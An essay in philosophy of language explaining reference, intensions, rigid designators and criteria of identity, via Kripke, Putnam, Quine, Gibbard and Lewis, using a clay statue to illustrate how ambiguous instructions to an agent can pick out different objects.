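# How context decides which properties a term treats as essential, and what follows for giving AI systems goals in words

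## What a term picks out, and what it would pick out in other situations

Reference is the relation between words and the things they stand for. Philosophers of language study it in the actual situation, where "David" may stand for one particular statue. They also study it in situations that never happened or haven't happened yet. For example, the statue might have been taller, or its clay might have been made into pots instead. Such situations matter when giving instructions, because an instruction is mostly about the future, and its words must still pick something out after things have changed.

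Suppose an owner tells an agent, human or artificial, "keep the statue David safe". David here is an imaginary clay figure of a boy with a sling, and the clay has begun to crack. The agent can repair the cracks with bronze, a little each year, until no clay remains. It can press the clay into a ball and seal it in a box, where it won't crack. It can take a mould, recast the figure in bronze and throw the clay away, or it can replace the statue with a bought copy. Which of these keeps David safe depends on which of the resulting objects would be David, and the instruction doesn't specify that.

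### Referents, possible worlds and intensions

The referent of a term is the thing it picks out in the actual situation. The referent of "David" is the cracked figure on the owner's plinth. Nouns have something similar, which philosophers often call an extension. The extension of "chess player" is the class of individuals the noun applies to, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*.

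A possible world is a complete way things are or could have been. The actual world is one, and another is just like it except that David is made of bronze. Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are and whether the non-actual ones exist in any sense, but the statue example doesn't depend on the answer. This version of the clay David comes from Pelman's doctoral thesis, *Reference and Modality* (2007), which also takes no position on the dispute.

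The intension of a term is the rule that gives what the term picks out in each possible world. Rudolf Carnap worked the idea out in the 1940s, and it deals with an old puzzle about substitution. "Eight" and "the number of the planets" have the same referent, yet eight is necessarily greater than seven and the number of the planets is not, since there could have been six. The two expressions have different intensions because they pick out different numbers in some other possible worlds. Intensions do not capture everything about meaning, since "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible world and still seem to differ in meaning. But the intension of an instruction gives an agent most of what it needs, which is what the instruction would be about if things went differently.

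To work out the intension of "David", we have to say which changes David could go through and still be David. A property is essential to a thing if the thing could not lack it and still be that thing. If David could not have been bronze, consisting of clay is essential to it; otherwise, David just happens to consist of clay.

A criterion of identity is the condition that makes something in another situation the same thing as this one. It must be sufficient as well as necessary, whereas an essential property need only be necessary. Being a dog is presumably essential to Fido, but plenty of dogs are not Fido. A criterion of identity also differs from a way of recognising the thing. The owner may recognise David by a chip on the left foot without supposing that the chip makes it David.

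Context is the circumstances of an utterance, including the speaker's interests and what the audience takes for granted. An owner who says "keep David safe" while planning an exhibition of figure sculpture has different interests from one who says it to a laboratory that is about to date the clay. Everyone agrees that if two statues are called David, context helps to settle which object the speaker means. People disagree much more about whether context can also settle what would count as that object in a changed situation.

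### Names and descriptions

A description picks out whatever fits it. For example, suppose David's shape is that of a boy with a sling, with certain exact measurements. In each possible world, "whatever has David's shape" picks out the thing that has that shape there, whatever its history. By contrast, on the view that most of the later debate starts from, a name attaches to a thing and picks out that same thing in other worlds, even if the thing no longer fits what people believed about it.

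"Bachelor" applies to someone because he is a man who has never married, and that condition is the word's meaning. But a child whose parents named her "Merlot" has that name whatever her relation to the grape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*, which uses both examples, notes that something must connect a name to its bearer, but this need not be part of the name's meaning and may just be how people have used the name before. People can even associate a false description with a name and still refer to the right person, as when they think of Columbus as the first European to visit the Americas.

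A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. Saul Kripke, who introduced the expression, argued that ordinary names are rigid.

English does not reliably mark whether a speaker is using a term as a description or as a label, and "the statue David" has something of both. There is no settled theory either. Pelman reviewed proper names, nouns for natural kinds such as "water", definite descriptions such as "the spy", and phrases such as "that philosopher", and for each he found some philosophers who treat it as a plain description and others who treat it as a label. An agent that reads the instruction therefore has to choose between these readings before it can consider the question of clay and bronze.

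### Three things that fix an intension

According to Pelman, a term's intension depends on how the term picks out its referent, the criterion of identity, and what the actual referent is like. He presents this as a "calculator" that takes a value for each of these and returns the intension.

In each world, a description picks out whatever meets its stated condition there. The criterion of identity and the nature of the actual referent make no difference to the result.

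Working out what a name picks out in other worlds takes more steps. We first find the actual referent and list its properties. A statue, for example, consists of this clay, has this shape and stands on this plinth. We then use the criterion of identity to select from the list. The criterion "same material as the original" selects the clay, and "same shape as the original" selects the shape. In every other world, the name picks out whatever has the selected property. An agent needs both the criterion and the facts about the statue, since it can't apply "same material" without knowing what the statue consists of, and can't use even a full chemical report without knowing whether chemistry counts.

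The material criterion belongs to mereological essentialism, the doctrine that a thing's parts are essential to it, which Roderick Chisholm held. The shape criterion follows from a proposal by Michael Burke. When an object is both a statue and a piece of copper, Burke held that the sort that brings the widest range of properties determines what the object is, and he took that sort to be the statue.

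Now take four possible worlds, each with a single candidate for being David:

- The clay statue is the same clay in the same shape, as things are now.
- The bronze statue has the same shape, but bronze has replaced the clay bit by bit.
- The clay ball is the same clay, which someone has pressed into a ball.
- The bronze ball has both a new material and a new shape.

The table shows which of them each term picks out, given that the actual object is a clay statue.

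| Term | Clay statue | Bronze statue | Clay ball | Bronze ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description: "whatever has David's shape" | yes | yes | no | no |
| Name "David", material criterion | yes | no | yes | no |
| Name "David", shape criterion | yes | yes | no | no |

If "David" is a name and the material criterion is correct, the agent that presses the clay into a ball and seals the box has preserved David, and the agent that slowly turns the figure to bronze has lost it. If the shape criterion is correct, the first agent has lost David and the second has preserved it. Most owners would be appalled by the sealed box. Their reaction is some evidence against the material criterion, but not very strong, because keeping David "safe" may require more than David's survival. An owner could accept that the ball is David and still object that David has been badly damaged.

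The table leaves out partial change, though repairs nearly always change only part of an object. If every part is essential under the material criterion, a single patch of fresh clay leaves the owner with a different object, so the agent cannot mend the statue without destroying it. A looser version would allow some new clay, but someone would have to specify how much.

### When the statue is not what the owner thinks

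The description and the name with a shape criterion give the same answers in all four columns only because the actual object has the shape that the description mentions. So it can still matter which of them the owner used.

Suppose the owner orders a statue, but the supplier packs a ball of clay by mistake. The owner names the thing inside the sealed crate "David", so the name attaches to the ball. If shape is the criterion, then in other worlds "David" picks out whatever has the same shape as that ball, which includes the clay ball and the bronze ball but neither statue. The description still picks out the clay statue and the bronze statue. An agent that follows the name will guard the ball, while one that follows the description will open the crate and report that it contains nothing to keep safe.

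Pelman grants that such a mistake is unlikely when the property is visible. Mistakes about hidden properties are more likely, and he mentions a statue made of clay-like plaster. If David turns out to be plaster, then a name with a material criterion picks out plaster things in other worlds, and the clay statue in the table would not be David. The owner and the agent could agree on both the name and the criterion and still both be wrong about what the instruction protects until someone tests the material.

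What a name refers to also depends on how it was introduced. People can introduce a name by pointing at something, or by giving a description that is used only once, to fix the referent. Pelman's example is "Aristotle". Suppose Aristotle's wife Pythias secretly wrote all his books. If the name was attached directly to the man, it still refers to him. If it was introduced for whoever was in fact the last great philosopher of antiquity, it refers to her, even when we talk about possible situations in which she wrote nothing. Similarly, if an owner says "let 'David' be the statue that won the prize", but the records are wrong and someone else's statue won, "David" refers to that other statue.

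These possibilities also limit what one can learn from watching how people use a word. With two materials, two shapes and two criteria, Pelman's calculator has nine rows, eight for names and one for the description, but only four patterns of yes and no. Three rows share the pattern "both statues, neither ball": the description and the names of the clay and bronze statues with a shape criterion. So an agent that has seen its owner accept the bronze statue and reject the clay ball still cannot tell which rule the owner is following. It will find out only in a case where the rules give different answers, and it may already have acted by then.

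### The same thing, or only a similar one

If "David" is rigid, it picks out the same thing in every world, but rigidity doesn't determine what counts as the same thing. The name is rigid in both of its rows in the table, yet the rows differ on whether the bronze statue and the clay ball count as David. Knowing that the name is rigid is therefore not enough for an agent to keep track of David.

The same holds for nouns. Philosophers have often reasoned that since "water" is rigid, and the water around us is H2O, the word picks out H2O in every possible world. Pelman objects that this conclusion also needs a premise about identity, specifically about what counts as the same stuff. One possible world might have a drinkable, colourless liquid of some other composition, and in another H2O might be a pink solid. "Water" picks out only the pink solid if being the same stuff means having the same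 composition, but it picks out the liquid if being the same stuff means looking, tasting and flowing the same way. Someone who asks for a tank of water hasn't specified which they mean, just as the owner of the statue hadn't, although in most houses the difference will never matter.

Even a description can be rigid, depending on the criterion for counting things as the same. "Whatever has David's shape" picks out the clay statue in one world and the bronze statue in another. These are two things by the material criterion, so the description is not rigid, but they are one thing by the shape criterion, which makes it rigid. The yes and no entries are the same under both criteria.

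If having David's shape were enough to be David, as the shape criterion says, every good copy would be David, and the agent could sell the original and buy a cast. That cannot be right for an individual object, even if something like it is right for a stuff such as water. For changes over time, Pelman adopts a fairly simple repair, which is to require that the thing keep its shape continuously. The figure that turns to bronze bit by bit then remains David, while the cast from a mould is a new statue and the bought copy was never David.

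The repair fails across possible worlds because nothing continues from one world into another. Chisholm described a series of worlds in which Adam becomes slightly more like Noah, and Noah slightly more like Adam, at each step. The series ends in a world exactly like ours, except that the man with all of Adam's properties is Noah. Blocking the series requires a property that Adam has in every world where he exists and that nobody else could have. Pelman thinks that some such property must lie behind any name of an individual, but admits that it is extremely difficult to say what it is. The table avoids the problem by allowing one candidate per world, but an agent with a catalogue of replicas can't assume there is only one.

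### What sets the criterion of identity?

Two of the three inputs to the calculation are familiar. How the owner used the word is a question about language, which we can ask the owner, and a laboratory can determine what the statue consists of. The third input, the criterion of identity, is stranger. Pelman's *A Blueprint for a Calculator of Intensions*, an earlier and shorter statement of the account, illustrates this with a visit to Mars, which the thesis retells at length. The Martians show visitors from Earth a purple jelly, "T", and ask for help identifying T in other possible worlds. The visitors assume that its physical composition makes it T, while the Martians assume that its look and feel does. Both apply the word correctly to the sample in front of them, and no further test on the sample would show either to be wrong.

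In the thesis, Pelman leaves open whether there is a correct criterion of identity to discover. If there isn't, people simply stipulate one, and the calculator uses what they stipulate. Pelman (2024), in *Possible world semantics meets metaphysics*, instead treats criteria of identity as an objective feature of the actual world, like the chemical composition of a liquid. They help determine what a name picks out without being part of what the name means. So "Aristotle" is not ambiguous between a man with Aristotle's mind in another body and a man with Aristotle's body and another mind. The name means this person, and facts about the actual world determine which of the two candidates he is. Pelman assumes that the criteria are objective, and cites the very long history of argument about ships, statues and persons as a sign that people regard them that way. That seems right about how people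 argue, but it doesn't show that the arguments have an answer.

Other philosophers think that what a thing is depends on how we describe it or think of it. On this view, the clay ball is the same lump as David but not the same statue, and there is no further fact about whether they are the same thing. David Lewis's counterpart theory makes this view systematic by letting a thing in another possible world stand for one in ours if it resembles it closely enough.

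Whom or what the agent should consult depends on whether the criterion of identity comes from the statue itself or from the people talking about it. If the statue's own nature fixes the criterion, the owner can be mistaken about which object would be David, just as the owner can be mistaken about the plaster. An agent that did exactly what the owner expected might then fail to keep David safe. If the criterion comes from the owner's interests, or from what owner and agent both take for granted, no such mistake is possible in a plain case, and the agent needs to know about the exhibition or the laboratory more than about metaphysics.

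## The view that a thing's nature decides what is essential to it

In the 1960s and 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for the view that a thing's own nature determines what is essential to it. They first argued that names and nouns keep referring to the same things whatever speakers believe about those things. They then moved from this claim about words to claims about what the things themselves could have been, a step that is much harder to defend.

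Around 1970, many philosophers thought that whether a property is necessary to a thing depends on how we describe the thing. On this view, the man described as "Nixon" might have lost the 1968 election, but the same man described as "the winner" could not have. Kripke replied in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the text of lectures he gave in January 1970, that everybody understands someone who points at Nixon and says "he might have lost", and that only a philosophical theory would lead anyone to object that whether this is true depends on the description.

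### Aristotle without his achievements

Kripke first attacked the theory, which he traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name is short for a description. For example, "Aristotle" might mean "the man who taught Alexander the Great". Kripke's modal argument, which concerns possibility and necessity, is that if the name means this description, then it is a necessary truth that Aristotle, if he existed, taught Alexander. But Aristotle could have lived without ever teaching anyone, so the name does not mean the description.

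John Searle had already seen the difficulty and proposed that a name is associated with a loose cluster of descriptions. On his view, Aristotle need not have taught Alexander, but he must have had at least some of the properties people commonly attribute to him. Kripke denied this too. Aristotle might have done none of the things we remember him for. Hitler might have spent his whole life quietly in Linz, and when we describe that possibility we are still talking about him.

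A defender of the description theory could say that speakers first use the description to pick out a man in the actual world. "Aristotle might never have taught" would then mean that the man who in fact taught Alexander might never have taught. Kripke answered with a sentence that doesn't contain "might", "Aristotle was fond of dogs". This sentence is true of a possible situation only if Aristotle himself is fond of dogs there, whoever taught Alexander in that situation.

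More elaborate descriptions survive the modal argument. "The man who taught Alexander in the actual world" picks out Aristotle in every possible world where he exists, much as a name would. Anna Pilatova (2005), in *A User's Guide to Proper Names*, concludes that the modal argument rules out some description theories without establishing that names are rigid. That seems right, but it matters less here than it may appear to, because a description tied to the actual world also refers to the same man whatever we imagine being different about him.

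A description can still fix the referent when someone introduces a word. In Kripke's example, someone declares that "one metre" is to be the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. That person knows, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. Yet if somebody had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre, so the length we use to pick out the unit is not essential to the stick. Even the properties we find most important in a thing need not be essential to it.

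### Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke used a story about the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that a description need not determine whom a speaker is talking about, even in the actual world. Many people know only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms settles every question about the whole numbers). Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had done the work and died, and that his friend Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and received the credit.

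If the description determines the referent, then people who know only this one "fact" about Gödel have been referring to Schmidt all along. Kripke's second premise is that they have been referring to Gödel, and have a false belief about him rather than a true belief about Schmidt. It follows that the description doesn't determine the referent. The second premise is a judgement about a story, and researchers have since tested it in surveys. Kripke also gave a real example. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If so, "Peano discovered the axioms" is a common mistake, whereas on the description theory it would be trivially true.

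Changing the description to "the man to whom people attribute the proof" would make it circular, because people can only attribute a proof to Gödel if they can already refer to him. If everyone used this description, they would all be attributing the proof to whomever they attribute it to, and nobody would have said who that is.

Kripke proposed instead that a name spreads through a chain of speakers. Someone introduces it, by pointing or by giving a description, and others pick it up, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A speaker who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" can refer to him this way, even if they can't tell him from any other physicist. The speaker may even be mistaken about where the name came from, because the reference depends on the actual chain. Kripke did not claim this was a complete theory. For example,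 the name "Santa Claus" has a chain leading back to a historical saint, but children who use it probably don't refer to him.

Sometimes a speaker cares less about the person named than about whoever fits a description. Someone who asks what Aristotle meant in a passage wants to know about its author, whoever that was. Kripke allowed that the speaker may in a sense be referring to the author, but denied that this changes what the name stands for. A speaker who learns that somebody else wrote the passage will stop using the name "Aristotle" and ask about the real author.

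### What speakers decide and what they do not

On this account, speakers choose what to name, and their intention to go on using a word as others use it keeps the word attached to its referent. They also decide which possible situations to talk about. Kripke compared this with throwing two dice, A and B. In one of the thirty-six possible results, A shows six and B shows five. No one asks how we know that the die showing six in that result is A, because that is how we described the result. In the same way, we can describe a situation as one in which Nixon loses, without having to search through possible worlds for somebody sufficiently like him.

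According to Kripke, speakers do not decide whether the situation they describe is possible. If we say "suppose Nixon had been an inanimate object", it is clear whom we mean, but if Nixon is essentially a living thing, no possible situation fits the words. His essential properties limit what could happen to him, and speakers' intentions in using the name "Nixon" do not change those limits.

This challenges Pelman's calculator, which needs a criterion of identity before a name can pick out anything in another world. Kripke thought it was a mistake to demand such a criterion first, because we start with the object in front of us and ask what might have happened to it. That works well for imagined situations, but it is less help to an agent that returns after ten years of repairs and finds a bronze figure on the plinth, since the agent cannot stipulate that the figure is David. Kripke accepted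 that we can sensibly ask this kind of question, such as whether a table is still the same table given what happened to its molecules, and he thought the answer would sometimes be indeterminate.

It can also be unclear what we have named. When parents point to a baby and name it, they point equally at the baby's body, and if a person and a body are different things, something must make the name belong to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* describes the appeal to stipulation as a promissory note for this reason. Pointing at the plinth raises the same problem, because a statue and a lump of clay are both there, and they may have different essential properties. An essentialist can say that the owner meant the statue, and that the statue's nature then decides what is essential to it. But in that case the owner's intentions have selected what sort of thing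 "David" names, as well as a spot on the plinth, and much of the disagreement about clay and bronze may depend on that choice.

### Necessary truths that people had to discover

The planet Venus had one name, "Hesperus", as a bright object in the evening sky and another, "Phosphorus", as a bright object in the morning sky. It took observation to find out that these were the same object. Kripke argued that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is nevertheless necessary, and the argument is short:

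- Everything is necessarily identical with itself.
- If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y.
- It is true of x that it is necessarily identical with x. So if x and y are the same thing, y is also necessarily identical with x.
- "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both rigid, and both name Venus. So "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every possible world where Venus exists.

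In symbols, the third step is ∀x∀y(x = y → □(x = y)), where the box means "necessarily". This step is about things rather than words. We use rigidity only at the end, when we apply the result to a sentence with two names.

Something can be necessary even if we can learn it only by investigation, because whether we can know it without investigation is a separate question from whether it could have been otherwise. Kripke accepted that people could have had exactly the evidence that early astronomers had, and used the same two names for what they saw, while looking at two different planets. But at least one of those planets would not have been Venus, so this isn't a situation in which Venus fails to be itself. Similarly, before anyone proves a mathematical conjecture, it may "turn out" true or false, but whichever it is, it is necessarily so.

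So far, however, the only essential property that anyone has discovered is Venus's being Venus. Kripke's claims about origin go much further. We could, in principle, discover that Elizabeth II was the child of Harry and Bess Truman. But if she in fact grew from a particular sperm and egg, Kripke could not see how a woman who grew from a different pair could be her. That woman might have looked the same and even become queen, but she would have been someone else. Likewise, if a table was made from one block of wood, a table made from another block would be a different table, however similar. Lewis thought that such judgements shift with the context.

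One reason to believe Kripke is that we usually imagine what might have happened by keeping the world's history fixed up to some moment and letting it go differently afterwards. Elizabeth could have become a pauper, because her life could have gone that way after her birth. But no change during her life could have given her different parents. Kripke suggested that this might be made into a general principle about essence, though he told his audience that many of them would probably not be convinced, at least not right away.

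In a footnote he tried to give something closer to a proof. Suppose a carpenter had made the table, B, from its block, A, and at the same time had made another table, D, from a different block, C. B and D would be distinct, and distinct things are necessarily distinct. So even if the carpenter had made only D, and nothing from A, D would not have been B.

The proof shows that D is not B. It shows that B could not have come from C only if any table made from C would have been D, and someone who doubts that origins are essential has no reason to grant this. Nathan Salmon criticised the footnote in 1979, and in the preface to the 1980 edition Kripke said he now saw problems in it too. He added that he had not meant to prove essentialism from the theory of reference alone.

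Kripke also thought that what a thing is made of is essential to it, but he warned against confusing the question of what it could have been like from the start, which he was asking, with the question of what changes it can survive. If he is right, nobody could have made David out of bronze to begin with. It doesn't follow that David can't turn to bronze, a little each year, and remain David. The owner's instruction raises the question of what David can survive, so Kripke's conclusion doesn't settle it, even if he is right.

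### Twin Earth

Putnam extended the argument to nouns. In "Meaning and Reference" (1973) he imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to ours. The liquid in its rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and its English speakers call it "water". But it has a different, complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, before chemistry had developed on either planet, an Earth speaker and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings when they used the word.

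Putnam's other premise is that the Earth speaker's "water" nonetheless applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ, in 1750 as much as today. So what speakers have in mind does not alone determine what their words apply to, and their surroundings must play a part. One could object that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and so to both. Putnam would answer that people on Earth intended the word for the same liquid as the samples around them, and that XYZ was never that liquid, although nobody could have known it then.

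He then turned to possible worlds. To explain "water", we point to some and say "this liquid is water". On Putnam's account, something in another possible world is water if it is the same liquid as our sample, meaning that it has the same important physical properties. Once we know that our sample is H2O, we can conclude that no possible world contains water that isn't H2O. We can imagine evidence that would convince us that water has some other composition, so another composition is "conceivable but it isn't possible", as Putnam puts it in a line from the paper that Salmon quotes in *How Things Have to Be*.

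In a longer paper, "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam said that which properties are important depends on our interests, although normally the important properties of a liquid are those of its underlying structure. This is a considerable concession, because if a cook and a chemist can properly count different properties as important, their interests partly determine what is the same liquid, as well as which liquid they are pointing at.

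### Discovery, error and disagreement

The view explains very well how people learn about things. When chemists found out what water consists of, they learned something about the stuff people had been drinking all along. If "water" had meant "clear, drinkable liquid" before and "H2O" afterwards, the chemists would only have changed what the word meant. The view also explains how a whole community can be wrong about the thing it is talking about, as most people may be about Peano.

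It also explains disagreement. Suppose one historian believes Gödel proved his theorem and another believes he stole it. They disagree about one man. If each used "Gödel" to mean whoever fitted their own beliefs, they might be talking about two different men and not disagreeing. Similarly, an owner and an agent seldom share all the same beliefs about the statue, but the instruction is still about one statue.

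However, nearly all of this comes from the account of reference. For the two historians to disagree about Gödel, they must both use the name to refer to the same man, and it doesn't matter whether he could have had different parents. Essences are needed only when people disagree about what a thing could have been, or about what would still be that thing. The success of the theory of names therefore supports objective essences less than it seems to.

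### From rigidity to essence

Pelman's objection, that rigidity leaves open what makes something the same thing, has wide support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kripke and Alvin Plantinga both defend rigid names but disagree about whether a person could have had different parents.

Salmon sets out the argument about water in full, including the premise that Pelman found missing. In slightly simplified form it runs:

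- In any possible world, something is water if and only if it is a sample of the liquid that this actual sample belongs to.
- This sample is H2O.
- If some sample of a liquid has a certain chemical composition, then in every possible world every sample of that liquid has it.
- So in every possible world, all water is H2O.

The argument is valid. The first premise comes from the meaning of "water", and chemists can establish the premise about the sample by testing it. But the premise that a liquid keeps its composition in every possible world is already a claim about the essence of liquids, and it comes from neither the meaning of the word nor the chemistry. Someone who thinks water could have had a different composition can deny that premise while accepting the whole theory of reference and every chemical result.

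An essentialist might try to avoid it by changing the definition. Scott Soames proposed that we introduce "water" for the kind whose instances share the properties that explain how our samples behave, such as why they boil and freeze when they do. Since the samples turn out to behave this way because they are H2O, it follows directly that all possible water is H2O. Penelope Mackie described a similar move that puts chemical composition in the definition.

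Salmon replies that this gives us a new word, say "waterchemistry", for whatever has the chemical composition that water actually has. All possible waterchemistry is then H2O, but only in the way that everything with the colour of this blue shirt is blue. Someone who thinks water could have had another composition will agree, and add that in that case some water would not have been waterchemistry. I think Salmon has the stronger argument. The new definition also lets the speaker decide more than an essentialist should want, because someone else could equally introduce a word for whatever looks and tastes like our samples, and then composition would not matter.

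A better reply is to accept that the premise is separate and defend it. Kripke did not claim to derive essences from language alone, and Salmon's objection does not show that the premise is false. The best reason to believe it is that composition explains many of a substance's other properties. A liquid's boiling point and what it dissolves depend on its molecules, so if we imagine the liquid without those molecules, it is hard to say why it would still be the same liquid. As Pilatova notes, this involves a form of scientific realism, the view that successful science describes how things really are.

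Many people will find that acceptable for water, but it helps much less with statues. A chemist can find out what David is made of, but no science explains the behaviour of statues by an underlying structure they share, so the best argument for essentialism about liquids has no obvious counterpart for statues. The essentialist about statues has to rely on judgements about cases, such as Kripke's about the table. Kripke considered intuition very strong evidence for anything, and perhaps it is, but it is strongest where people share it and where it doesn't change with how the question is worded.

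### Necessary properties that are not essential

Kit Fine has raised a different problem, about what it means to call a property essential. Kripke, like most philosophers since, used the modal definition, which counts a property as essential to a thing if the thing could not lack it. In "Essence and Modality" (1994), Fine argued that this definition counts too many properties as essential.

On the usual view of sets, whenever Socrates exists, the set that contains only him exists too. So Socrates could not exist without belonging to this set, and by the modal definition belonging to it is essential to him. But belonging to the set seems to have nothing to do with what Socrates is, since one could understand his nature completely without knowing about sets. The set, however, is what it is because Socrates is its member. His membership is therefore necessary to both him and the set but essential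 only to the set, so being necessary to a thing cannot be the same as being essential to it.

Socrates is also necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, since distinct things could not have been identical, but being distinct from it is not part of what he is.

Fine concluded that a thing's essence is what it is, rather like a definition of a thing instead of a word, and that necessary truths hold because of the essences of things. This fits the view that a thing's nature decides what is essential to it, because the nature now explains the limits on what is possible. It also makes essences harder to find, since even a complete list of what is true of Socrates in every possible world would not show which items belong to his nature. Some defenders of the modal definition reply by restricting it, for example to intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its relations to other things.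 That excludes the examples of the set and the tower, but it also puts Kripke's best-known case in doubt, because coming from particular parents is a relation to other people.

The modal definition is still the convenient one for working out the intension of "David", since the definition and the intension are both about possible worlds. But Fine's examples show that a necessary property may be of little use to an agent trying to identify something. David could not exist without belonging to the set that contains only David, and knowing this doesn't help an agent decide whether the bronze figure on the plinth is David.

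## The view that context decides what is essential

Kripke used the example of Nixon to argue against a view that owed much to the logician W. V. O. Quine. In two 1953 papers, Quine based his case on the puzzle about the number of planets, then counted as nine. If nine itself is necessarily greater than seven, this should hold however we refer to it, so the number of planets is necessarily greater than seven. But there might have been only five planets. Quine concluded that nine is necessarily greater than seven only relative to a description.

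Quine later gave another example in *Word and Object* (1960). One might say that mathematicians are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, and that cyclists are necessarily two-legged but not necessarily rational. A man who is both seems necessarily rational but only contingently two-legged when we describe him as a mathematician, and the reverse when we describe him as a cyclist. Quine saw no sense in asking which property the man has necessarily when we have neither description in mind.

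An essentialist can accept everything Quine assumes about the words "mathematician" and "cyclist" and still hold that a man who is both is essentially rational, or essentially two-legged, or neither. It may be necessary that all mathematicians are rational, but it doesn't follow that a particular mathematician could not have lacked reason. In the same way, it is necessary that bachelors are unmarried, but any bachelor could have married.

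The logician Arthur Smullyan had made a similar reply about numbers in 1948. "The number of the planets is necessarily greater than seven" has two readings. With P for "numbers the planets", they are roughly:

- □∃x(Px ∧ x > 7): necessarily, some number numbers the planets and is greater than seven.
- ∃x(Px ∧ □(x > 7)): some number in fact numbers the planets, and that number is necessarily greater than seven.

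The sentence is false on the reading where the necessity operator (the box) comes first. On the other reading it is true, because the number in question is nine, and that reading follows from the premises.

Quine accepted that this removes the paradox. Divers (2017), in *De Re Modality in the Late 20th Century*, stresses that Quine never called talk of a thing's necessary properties unconditionally meaningless. He objected that Smullyan's solution requires an object to have some of its traits necessarily and others contingently, "by whatever name or none". Quine called this doctrine Aristotelian essentialism, and he thought science had no use for it.

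Rudolf Carnap and Alonzo Church had hoped to commit themselves to less by restricting the logic to concepts, on the assumption that any two ways of specifying the same concept are synonymous. Quine gave a short proof that nothing meets this requirement. If we take any condition that picks out a thing and add a truth that doesn't hold by meaning alone, such as "and there are penguins", the longer condition picks out the same thing but isn't synonymous with the original.

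As Divers tells the story, Kripke simply accepted what Quine thought such claims required, that a thing has an essence however we describe it. The philosophers Quine was addressing had explained necessity as truth in virtue of meaning, and necessity of that kind would vary with the description. Kripke meant a kind of necessity that does not depend on words at all, so neither philosopher refuted the other. It remained open whether anyone could make sense of "David could not have been bronze" without accepting that David has an essence whatever we call it.

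### Two names for one lump of clay

Allan Gibbard's "Contingent Identity" (1975) describes a case in which plain names raise the same problem as descriptions. A sculptor models the upper and lower halves of a clay figure of the infant Goliath, then sticks them together. This creates a statue, "Goliath", and a lump of clay, "Lumpl", at the same moment. A day later the sculptor smashes the figure, destroying both. The statue and the lump therefore began and ended at the same times, and had the same position, weight and atoms throughout.

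If the sculptor had squeezed the wet clay into a ball, it seems Lumpl would have survived and Goliath would not. An essentialist can reason that Lumpl has a property Goliath lacks, so they must be two things. But then two objects occupied the same place for as long as they existed, and differed only in what might have happened to them.

Gibbard found it more reasonable to say that there was one object. On his account, people introduce a name for a thing as a member of some sort, and the sort supplies the criterion of identity. When we ask what might have happened to Goliath, we follow a statue through the imagined changes, and when we ask about Lumpl we follow a lump. Whether the object could survive squeezing therefore depends on how we refer to it. It could as Lumpl but not as Goliath, and the question has no answer independent of such a name.

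It follows that Goliath is Lumpl but might not have been, which contradicts Kripke's proof that identities are necessary. Gibbard accepted the proof's principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. But he denied that "is necessarily identical with Lumpl" expresses a property that the object has regardless of which name is used for it.

For the statue on the owner's plinth, this explains where Pelman's calculator can get the criterion of identity it needs as an input. If the owner introduced "David" as the name of a statue, the criterion for statues comes with the name. For an essentialist, the owner's intentions determine which of two objects "David" names, whereas for Gibbard they determine which of two ways of following a single object goes with the name. Either way, the agent has to find out whether the owner meant the statue or the clay.

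Gibbard's story uses two halves so that the clay and the statue begin to exist at the same moment. Clay is usually older than the statues people make from it. If David's clay lay in a riverbank for a thousand years before anyone shaped it, then it has a past that the statue lacks, and the two cannot be the same thing, whatever we call them. Gibbard's argument covers only the unusual case where the two coincide from beginning to end.

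### Counterparts

Lewis already had a theory that can yield Gibbard's verdict without depending on names. It holds that nothing is in more than one possible world. Lewis (1983) explains in *Philosophical Papers* that a world is a very large object, with galaxies, planets and people among its parts, and that no two worlds share a part. David is therefore only in the actual world, and other worlds contain only counterparts of David. Lewis (1968) describes a thing's counterparts in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* as those that resemble it closely in important respects, and more closely than the other things in their worlds do.

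David could have been bronze if at least one of its counterparts is bronze, and it is essentially clay if all of them are clay. Lewis gives the example that all your counterparts are probably human, and if so, you are essentially human.

In the notation that Quine distrusted, "someone is essentially human" is ∃x□Hx. Nencha (2022), in *Aristotelian essentialism in David Lewis's theory*, gives the translation into Lewis's theory:

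∃x (Ix@ ∧ ∀y ∀z (Wy ∧ Izy ∧ Czx → Hz))

The symbols mean:

- ∃x: there is something, x, such that
- Ix@: x is in the actual world, for which @ is the name
- ∀y ∀z: for every y and every z
- Wy: y is a possible world
- Izy: z is in y
- Czx: z is a counterpart of x
- Hz: z is human
- ∧ is "and", and → is "if … then"

The formula means that something in the actual world has only human counterparts, whatever world they are in. It no longer contains the box, only the ordinary logic that Quine accepted and a few added predicates. As long as C keeps the same meaning, replacing one name of a thing with another never turns a truth into a falsehood. But the formula requires a great many other worlds, with things in them, and most philosophers have found these hard to believe in.

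Resemblance also differs from identity in that one thing may closely resemble a second, and the second a third, though the first and third are not much alike. So a counterpart of David's counterpart may not be a counterpart of David. This answers Chisholm's puzzle about a series of worlds in which Adam and Noah gradually exchange all their properties. Each Adam is a counterpart of the one before, but the last, who has all of Noah's properties, resembles our Adam too little to be his counterpart. So Adam could not have been like that, and we don't need a hidden property that only Adam could have to explain why. One slightly odd result is that Adam could not have been like Noah, even though he could have been a man who could have been like Noah.

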